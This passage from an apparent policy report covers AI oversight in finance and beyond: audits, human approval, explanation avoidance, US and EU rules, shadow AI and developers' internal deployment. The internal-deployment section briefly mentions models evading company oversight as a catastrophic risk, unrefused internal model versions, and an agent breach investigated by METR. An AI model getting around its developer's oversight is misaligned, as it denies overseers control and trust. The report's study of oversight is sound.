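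In one of their examples, a line of credit secured on a house is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions would count it against the applicant, while the lender would go by its average effect. If the summary covers only past defaults, the regulator controls how the score treats those but not how it treats the line of credit.

Let f be the lender's ideal score and fᴾ the regulator's. When the two disagree about how risky borrowers are, and the summary and the simple model use the same variables, the regulator does better to allow complex models exactly when

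min_β E[(f − fᴾ − x_S′β)²] < min_β E[(fᴾ − x_S′β)²]

A ban on complex models is better when the audit's summary misses more of the disagreement between the lender and the regulator than a simple model misses of the regulator's own ideal score. Suppose a simple model misses 10 units of what the regulator wants. The ban does more harm than good if the summary misses 2 units of disagreement, but it is the better choice if the summary misses 12. Requiring simple models is therefore the right rule when the lender's interests are far from the regulator's in ways that the audit can't detect.

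Sometimes the two sides agree about every borrower's risk but care about different groups of borrowers. A ban on flexible models then achieves nothing, because a flexible model can be accurate for all the groups at once. A simple model has to give up accuracy for one group to gain it for another, so the ban would create a conflict between the two sides.

The regulator also has to choose which variables to put in the summary. A general audit uses the variables that best describe the model as a whole, as most explanation tools aim to do. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with the variables that best predict the disagreement. A regulator concerned about minority applicants should look at the variables most closely related to minority status, even if they have little effect on the average score.

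To test this, they used the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was XGBoost with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. Each model predicted whether the cardholder would default within two years. They assumed the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The table gives the results for the 20% of records they had set aside.

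| Rule | Approval gap between non-minority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | About 0 | 0.103 |
| Simple model that the regulator prefers | 1.0 | 0.114 |

The targeted audit almost removed the approval gap, and the error was about 10% lower than with the regulator's simple model, so both sides were better off. However, the average gap in scores was slightly larger under the targeted audit (0.040) than with the simple model (0.035).

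In their second test, which concerned recessions, Blattner and colleagues took another 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed, and assumed that all of them would default in bad times and none in good times. In bad times, the complex model without an audit had an error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's simple model. A targeted audit reduced the complex model's error to 0.156, so the regulator benefited from the complex model only when it was audited. The lender, by its own weighting of good and bad times, would have preferred a simple model of its own choosing (0.123) to a complex one under the targeted audit (0.131).

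Rudin could fairly object that a regression with five variables is a weak baseline. An explainable boosting machine with thirty variables might have closed much of the gap in accuracy while remaining readable. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does and knows which harm to look for. An audit of minority approvals would not reveal that a model is unfair to recently divorced people.

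Even so, the study suggests that r is partly under overseers' control. A firm that must document its model's most influential variables becomes legible in a way that may have nothing to do with harm. The reasons US lenders must give refused applicants are similarly limited, because they explain one decision at a time and would not reveal an approval gap. If the regulator asks about the gap directly, the easiest models to defend will be those with a small gap. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) uses a different economic model to question whether compulsory full transparency benefits the public.

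### A person who has to approve

Firms often make AI acceptable to overseers by requiring *human approval*, which means a person must accept an AI recommendation before it takes effect. About a fifth of the UK financial firms that answered the Bank of England's latest full survey had agents that needed approval for certain actions. Approval is very legible because the overseer can see who signed and when, and knows whom to ask if something goes wrong.

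Whether an explainable AI use is safer depends on the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer catches and the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns. Suppose a bank's AI system makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones leaves 100. If the same reviewer also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, that adds 98 new mistakes, so the review reduces the total only from 200 to 198.

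*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Green also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff for its errors. He would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

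Recent experiments mostly support his doubts, and several find that explanations make reviewers more likely to follow the AI. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Evaluators worked alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Those with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Compared with the recommendation alone, adding a rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions.

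*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a newer version of the research, is more critical of explanations. It found that recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read the rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The panel was itself judging which ideas were promising, so whether the AI was wrong is less certain here than it would be for a payment sent to the wrong account.

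Medicine offers a clearer standard, because a diagnosis is right or wrong. An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* asked laypeople and primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs with help from AI. When the AI was wrong, the laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if a language model also explained it, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). When the AI was right, explanations helped them more than the answer alone. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that written explanations made people rely more on predictions, whether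 correct or incorrect.

The physicians resisted wrong advice much better. Explanations did not clearly make them more accurate than the bare answer did, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This is the best evidence in favor of human approval, but it also shows that approvers need to be able to judge the case for themselves. A physician can look at the photograph and form an opinion before reading the AI's, while a bank employee who approves a refund after reading only the agent's summary of the case has nothing to compare it with.

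Human approval can become less effective as AI becomes more reliable. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each check takes two minutes, a careful reviewer finds a mistake about every 40 minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer finds one about every 33 hours, and few people stay alert that long. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A rational manager may then either delay using the AI, drop the reviewers and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps the reviewers alert. The last choice would be perverse, since the approval requirement would have led the firm to use a worse system to make its oversight look real.

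Financial firms and officials have begun to say similar things. In February 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that human-in-the-loop oversight was under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes. Three months later, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, described human checks on individual outputs as an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). They want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which the technology is used, as firms would have done before it arrived.

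Holding a named manager responsible for an AI system would give that manager a reason to test samples, set limits and watch the results, which can catch errors that a tired reviewer misses. But a name on an organization chart is at least as easy to show a regulator as a reviewer's signature, and it reduces harm only if the manager does the testing. Individual approval still makes sense for rare, large and irreversible actions. For example, a person who approves three payments a day, each above £1 million, has time to phone the recipients.

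### Explanations that people choose not to read

An explanation can't prevent harm if nobody looks at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. In the main experiment, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant chose between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could see the AI's prediction and, in many versions, an explanation of it.

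About 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants who earned a bonus when the loan was repaid were keener than others to see the prediction and more inclined to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, this difference almost vanished. Participants evidently avoided the explanation because they preferred not to learn that the profitable choice might be discriminatory, not because they objected to reading.

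Participants who saw explanations showing that the AI had penalized a borrower for being female or non-White were more likely to overrule it, even though its recommendation was the profitable one. This supports Rudin's point that explanations expose problems. It also means that the people best placed to act on an explanation may have the strongest reason to avoid reading it, since bonuses that depend on loan performance are common in lending.

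A second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and pay, and people still undervalued explanations. An AI had labeled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the AI had based its label on the gap, the label was probably wrong. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenter explained this reasoning to them.

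The participants in the experiment were making unfamiliar decisions, and a professional loan officer might learn from experience when an explanation is worth reading. A bank could check this if its software logs whether staff open an explanation before they accept a recommendation. It could compare how often explanations are opened by staff who earn bonuses on lending and by staff who don't, and how often they were opened for loans that later went wrong and for the rest. The bank could also show the explanation by default, or send it to a reviewer whose pay does not depend on the loan.

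## Which AI uses escape the view of boards and regulators?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns AI that firms told somebody about. Surveys count the systems in a bank's inventory, and supervisors approve the models a bank submits. If firms use a lot of AI that never reaches an inventory or a supervisor, counts of reported uses will overstate how much they favor legible systems. The largest gaps concern generative AI at US banks, systems that firms themselves judge to be outside a law, tools that employees use without permission, and AI that developers run inside their own companies.

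### US guidance on bank models

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. US examiners reviewed banks' models under it for fifteen years. It covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The law firm Davis Polk says examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, although it was legally only guidance.

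On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced their earlier guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). To count as a model, a quantitative method now has to be "complex". The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance doesn't apply to most banks with $30 billion or less in assets, though it may matter to those with unusually many or complex models. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other AI, such as a machine learning model that scores loans.

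| AI use at a large US bank | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Regression or tree-based model that scores loans | Yes |
| Spreadsheet that adds up a borrower's debts | No, simple arithmetic |
| Program that blocks any payment above a fixed limit | No, rule-based software |
| Language model that summarizes complaints | No, generative AI |
| Agent that makes payments | No, agentic AI |

Formal model review therefore now mainly covers older techniques, which are also easier to explain. But it doesn't cover everything that is easy to explain, such as a fixed payment limit. It also covers some models that nobody can read directly, such as those that combine hundreds of decision trees. The agencies accept that reviewers may have to compare such a model with others instead of evaluating its theory.

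The guidance probably excludes a large share of banks' AI systems. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that UK financial firms reported in 2026. If a large American bank had the same mix, more than half of its AI systems would be outside the guidance. The comparison is rough because British firms may list systems that an American bank would not record.

The agencies drew this boundary, so it does not show that banks prefer one kind of AI to another. At the same time, the agencies loosened oversight of familiar models by making the new guidance non-binding and, at the OCC, by withdrawing the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

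The exclusion could still change what managers choose. A manager who wants to avoid a long validation might now prefer a language model to a scorecard, which is the opposite of what the selection claim predicts. However, a risk officer may worry more about unwritten expectations than written ones. European banks delayed using machine learning in capital models partly because they did not know what their supervisors would accept, and American banks could hesitate to use agents for the same reason.

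### Duties that still apply

Generative AI is still subject to supervision, even though the guidance leaves it out. Banks have to choose suitable controls for it, and the agencies can act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argues that banks must still address the technology's risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

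American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, however, objects that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI agents on their own. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. That percentage exaggerates the change because there were few such lawsuits in 2021, but a bank without coverage would still have to pay for its own mistakes.

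OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". By early December 2026, more than seven months later, there was no sign of it. Responses to the request would have been the first systematic public evidence of how American banks control these systems.

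Bank examiners have meanwhile begun asking about AI in private. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that they were raising it in routine examinations by June 2026. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The last question concerns safety, and a bank could answer it without explaining any of a system's outputs.

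State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many that are too small to be among those the federal guidance was intended for. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The most detailed federal response came on November 4, when the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use by the consequences of failure, how much the system can do on its own, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated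 model that only helps staff draft documents.

That simple agent would probably not count as a model under the April guidance. The framework adds new technology to an old list, but it also sorts uses by something much closer to safety. Its suggested factors include the effect on customers and whether a mistake can be reversed, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Explainability is one of many factors on the list.

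The framework sets no requirements for banks, and it hedges its suggestions with "may" and "could". It also does not bind the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervise many other banks. Political pressure could lead to either tighter or looser oversight. State attorneys general want Congress to bring AI agents under closer oversight (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter requirements for smaller institutions (Randall 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has objected to recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank at all (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

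Supervisors can thus see more of the generative AI at American banks than the April footnote suggests. But what a bank tells its examiners is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether an examiner's question led to a serious test of a payment agent or to a short conversation about the bank's AI policy.

### When firms decide whether a law applies

Some laws leave firms to decide whether their own systems are covered. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. It must also publish the results and notify applicants. But the law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, this roughly means the employer relies on the score alone, gives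 it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers did not conclude that most of the employers had broken the law, because they could not see which ones used a covered tool. The 18 audits would represent 90% of covered employers if 20 used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did. The researchers called this "null compliance", since a missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law, used no such software, or had decided that the law did not cover its software.

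Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases is that a ratio below 0.8 deserves attention. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that level. The audited tools may have selected groups at similar rates, but employers with worse results had more reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits are a poor sample of the tools in use.

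In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforced the law. State auditors found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in the first two years. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

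The word "possible" matters because the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. Still, employers' behavior cannot explain the difference between one and 17, since both reviews covered the same companies. Much of what the city missed was on public websites. Applicants could hardly have reported it themselves, because people who never receive a notice do not know that software ranked them.

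The European Union's AI Act gives firms a similar choice but requires them to record it. The Act treats AI in certain areas, including hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight. A provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its name) can classify a system in one of these areas as not high-risk if it judges that the system does not pose a significant risk of harm. This exemption may apply to a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting résumés into a standard format, or only prepares material for a person's assessment. It never applies to systems that build profiles of individuals.

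A provider that relies on this exemption has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Registration gives regulators a list of providers' judgments to check, which New York City never had, although it does not show whether those judgments were right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty as part of a simplification package. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament kept the duty in the compromise they reached in May 2026.

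The same amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in these areas to December 2, 2027, so no one will be able to count the exemptions for some time. When the data arrive, the most useful comparison will be between similar products. If two résumé-screening tools do the same work and only one provider claims the exemption, the difference lies in how the companies classify their tools. A long list of exemptions would prove much less, since some exempt tools, such as those that only reformat résumés, are fairly harmless.

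### AI that employees use without approval

Employees can also use AI without their board's knowledge. The widest survey of this, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and presented AI-generated work as their own, and almost half said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. About two-thirds had relied on AI output without checking it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

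The 57% figure measures hiding AI use from a boss, which is different from using unapproved tools. A 2025 UK survey commissioned by Microsoft found that 71% of employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and about half did so every week. That result warrants caution because Microsoft sells AI tools that companies approve. But Project NANDA's research, which also found that budgets favored sales and marketing, supports it. Workers at more than 90% of the companies it studied regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription.

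All these figures date from 2024 and 2025, and they could have risen or fallen since. Many firms have bought AI for their staff, which turns unapproved use into approved use without changing what employees do. The tools have also become far more capable, so an employee using them without approval can now hand over a whole task instead of asking for a paragraph.

Much of this use is probably harmless. In Microsoft's survey, the most common purpose was drafting messages. But about a fifth of employees had used the tools for finance-related tasks, where a mistake or a leaked file could cost customers money. Nobody has estimated the expected harm, and an AI inventory will not help, because it lists only the uses the firm knows about.

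Unapproved use also fits poorly with the selection claim, which is about what firms choose. An employee who pastes a complaint into a chatbot has not made a decision on the bank's behalf. But the employer's choices can still contribute to unapproved use. In the Microsoft survey, 28% of those who used unapproved tools said they did so because their employer offered no approved option, while 41% said they were used to the tools from home. If a risk committee spends a year deciding whether staff may use a language model to summarize complaints, some will use one without approval. The committee's inventory will then omit a tool that staff rely on and nobody has tested.

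### AI that developers use inside the company

The companies that build the most advanced AI also use it themselves. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own systems inside the company, whether or not it also sells them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that this use is much harder to observe than a public release because it lacks the outside scrutiny that a release brings. When a company releases a model, customers report its faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. A regulator learns a good deal from this even if the company volunteers nothing.

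The systems may also be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Developers often use versions without the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests, because researchers need them. An internal system may also be able to read and change private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. If it helps design the next model, it affects everything the company later sells.

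Ordinary regulation handles internal AI systems badly for two further reasons. First, an internal system can pass gradually from experiment to daily use, gaining new tools and training data, without the launch date that gives a regulator a natural moment to ask for a product's test results. Second, a regulator needs information to establish that a system falls under its authority, but often cannot demand that information until its authority is established. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where inspectors work at the plant, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before a drug goes on sale.

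Two state laws now explicitly address internal use. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

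| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Quarterly, confidential | Quarterly, confidential |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Must developers register with the state? | No | Yes, every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None |

Both states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

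These laws give regulators information they would otherwise lack, but most of it is the company's own account. Neither law requires developers to hand over the test results behind their quarterly summaries or provides a way to verify the summaries. Companies must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. The public sees even less, because companies have to publish a report about a new model only when they release it to outsiders.

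Kwon and Casper treat this as difficult to fix. Using a model for research is both ordinary work and a way of testing the model. A broad rule could burden harmless experiments, and a narrow one would leave out important systems.

Incidents sometimes bring such systems to overseers' attention. After agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, METR, an independent organization that evaluates advanced AI, published a brief investigation of the agents' behavior. But overseers get this kind of evidence after the damage is done, and it covers one failure without the normal operations that led up to it.

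### What outsiders have learned about two developers

METR's work on Anthropic is the best example of an outsider examining internal use before an accident. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the company's February risk report on the risks of AI automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

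Readers could not see much of the evidence. The report relied on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, and METR had seen some of this material only because it was already working with the company on other projects. The review criticized the report's argument but did not find that the risk was high.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that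 it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and publishing the evidence would be dangerous if it really does show other developers what to do. But the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for the most important part of the case. METR also has no legal power to inspect anything. It saw the data because Anthropic agreed, and a developer with more to hide could refuse.

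Google DeepMind's published account is weaker evidence because the company chose what to measure. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

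The two statements may not contradict each other. The lab released several models between them, and AI can contribute a great deal to each improvement without making improvements come faster, for instance if the easy ones have run out. Researchers could test which explanation was right if this were a public product, but here they would need the company's internal records, and Google DeepMind has not had an assessment like METR's.

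### Has scrutiny pushed AI out of sight?

All these uses can be read as evidence against the selection claim. If firms chose AI mainly for its legibility, banks would not have filled their inventories with language models, and developers would not have their code rewritten by systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Firms evidently accept AI that is not legible to overseers when it is useful enough.

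Someone who believes the claim can argue that these uses also support it, because firms put legible AI where overseers look and obscure AI where they don't. This argument has some merit, since the claim was always more plausible where overseers examine each use. But if legible and hidden AI both count as support, the claim would fit almost anything a firm did. This broader version is worth believing only with evidence that scrutiny moved AI out of the areas overseers examine and into others, or at least kept it out of the examined areas.

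For developers, the timing is evidence against the idea that regulation pushed AI use in-house. Anthropic's chief executive had already said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code before SB 53 took effect, so that law cannot have caused this use. Kwon and Casper give a simpler motive, that automating scarce expertise brings a competitive advantage. A law that requires reports before release could still lead a company to keep a model internal for longer, but nobody has shown this happening.

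Banks had also adopted generative AI before the American agencies left it out of their guidance. It is just as common in the UK, where supervisors did not exclude it from their surveys and firms list it openly. In New York City, the students recorded what employers posted at one time and could not see what software those employers had used before the law. An employer that decides its tool is out of scope may still be using the same tool.

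The evidence from European banks is better. They used machine learning to challenge their capital models and to make loans, but mostly kept to regression in the models that supervisors approve. This is evidence that the need for approval largely kept machine learning out of those models. It does not show that machine learning moved, meaning that banks used more of it elsewhere as a result. The evidence compares uses at only one time, and machine learning was never common in capital models, so it did not leave them.

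Unapproved use by employees is the closest thing to a real shift of AI use out of overseers' view, because some people say they turned to outside tools when they had no approved one. But their employer may have offered nothing because of the cost, or because nobody had got around to it. A survey would have to ask employees whether their firm had rejected the tool, and why.

The OCC's framework allows a cleaner test than any of these. Since November 2026 its examiners have had a detailed list of questions about agents, while the Federal Reserve's examiners, who supervise many banks of similar size, have had no equivalent. If scrutiny displaces AI, national banks should start to adopt agents more slowly than those other banks, or shift the work to suppliers and to tasks that examiners rarely ask about. If the two groups show no such difference, the second reading becomes much less plausible.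 The comparison would need figures on AI use before and after the change, which the agencies could collect through the request for information they have yet to issue.

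## Does oversight attention end up in the wrong places?

No overseer can examine every use of AI, so an unreviewed use is not in itself a sign of poor oversight. Attention is in the wrong place when moving an hour of review from one use to another would prevent more harm. That depends on how much harm each use does and how much of it a reviewer can prevent.

### When moving an hour helps

Suppose a supervisor has 20 hours for two AI uses at a bank. The visible use, a loan model in the bank's inventory, has an expected harm (h) of 20. The hidden use, a payment agent that nobody has listed, has an expected harm of 80. After a hours of review, the harm that remains from a use is

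h · e^(−ka)

where k is the effectiveness of review. When k is 0.1, each hour removes about 10% of the remaining harm, for example because the reviewer finds a fault and the bank fixes it. In the table, k is always 0.1 for the loan model.

| Hours on the loan model | Hours on the agent | Total harm left if the agent is easy to review (k = 0.1) | Total harm left if the agent is hard to review (k = 0.01) |
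|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 36.8 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 17 | 29.4 | 82.3 |
| 0 | 20 | 30.8 | 85.5 |

If the agent is as easy to review as the loan model, spending all 20 hours on the loan model is a serious mistake. It leaves 82.7 units of harm, while the best split, about 3 hours on the loan model and 17 on the agent, leaves 29.4. If the agent is hard to review, the best split is roughly even and leaves only 3 fewer units of harm than spending all 20 hours on the loan model. In that case, spending all 20 hours on the agent would be worse than spending them all on the loan model.

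The next hour of oversight should go wherever k times the remaining harm is largest. At the start, that product is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the loan model and 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 for the hard-to-review agent, so the first hour should go to the loan model even though the agent does four times as much harm.

In the hard case, the supervisor gains more from better tools and access than from reallocating hours. If access to the agent's logs raised k from 0.01 to 0.05, the best split of hours would leave 48.9 units. The supervisor would still have to use the logs, because the total would stay at 82.7 if all 20 hours went to the loan model.

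The model assumes that the supervisor already knows about the agent. If finding it took five hours, the best split of the remaining 15 hours would leave 37.8 units in the easy case, so the search would be well worth the time. The model also leaves out deterrence. A bank may maintain its loan model well because it expects a review, and harm could rise if the reviews stopped.

Overseers may focus on the wrong places because of old habits or limits on their legal powers, so misplaced attention alone would not show that firms' choices about where to deploy AI are the cause.

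### What supervisors examine

In 2025, the FCA's David Geale and the Bank of England's Tom Mutton told the Treasury Committee that UK supervisors spend little time examining the inner workings of AI models. "We cannot check every position in a trading book," Mutton said, but supervisors can check the framework around it. He said it would be neither realistic nor appropriate to train every supervisor to examine an AI model. He also said that nobody could prevent every error, so firms should be able to limit the disruption and recover.

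Reviewing a bank's framework of general AI controls can be a good use of time because it may affect every AI use at the bank. Suppose each hour of this review removed only 2% of the remaining harm from both the loan model and the agent. After 20 hours, total harm would have fallen from 100 to 67, compared with 82.7 if the time had gone to the loan model alone. Reviewing the framework would reduce harm more at any rate above about 1% an hour, but only if the bank follows its own controls and they cover an agent that nobody has listed.

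Geale mentioned dedicated AI risk committees as an example of good practice. A supervisor can easily confirm that a bank has one, but would need to read the committee's minutes, and perhaps talk to the teams it turned down, to learn whether it has ever stopped a harmful use.

The FCA regulates around 50,000 firms. Geale said that it talks to the larger ones about AI they are considering and, before they go ahead, tries to establish that they have controls in place. This is probably sensible because large firms can harm more people, but a small lender with a bad model might never have such a conversation.

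In the United States, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide for state examiners on September 16, 2026. According to Targeted News Service, it covers both state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the guide also covers generative AI, which federal guidance on model risk leaves out.

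State examiners can check what a bank tells them about its use of AI. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026), they could ask a bank that reports no AI for its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes. These might reveal AI that a supplier added in a routine update, or lead to questions about tools that employees use without approval. Looking for unreported uses this way takes little extra work because the bank already keeps most of these records.

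The NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, suggests that a regulator may wish to begin with a form on which the company describes its own AI. The answers may indicate that the company's use is so limited, or so low in inherent risk, that no further inquiry is needed. This saves time when the answers are right. But it is also the clearest way for a company's choices to affect what regulators examine, because a company that underrates a harmful use could end the review before anyone else has looked at it.

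Regulators who go further want a lot of information. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* lists an AI system's purpose, data sources, validation procedures, risk classification and change history, and whether the company can explain an outcome. Regulators also ask who can step in when performance deteriorates. A company could answer most of these questions well even if its system treats some customers badly, though performance monitoring might reveal the problem if it measures the right thing.

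The OCC's framework for examiners of national banks comes closest to the model because it suggests classifying uses by what happens if they fail. The OCC also tells examiners to consider what AI adds to existing risks, such as credit or compliance risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. The framework is not binding, but banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

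It makes sense for examiners to put AI under existing categories, since a wrongful loan refusal does the same damage whether a person or a model made it. But this will make misplaced attention harder to measure. An examiner may record a day spent on a bank's loan model as a day on credit risk, and nobody will be able to count the hours that went to AI.

### Risk labels in federal inventories

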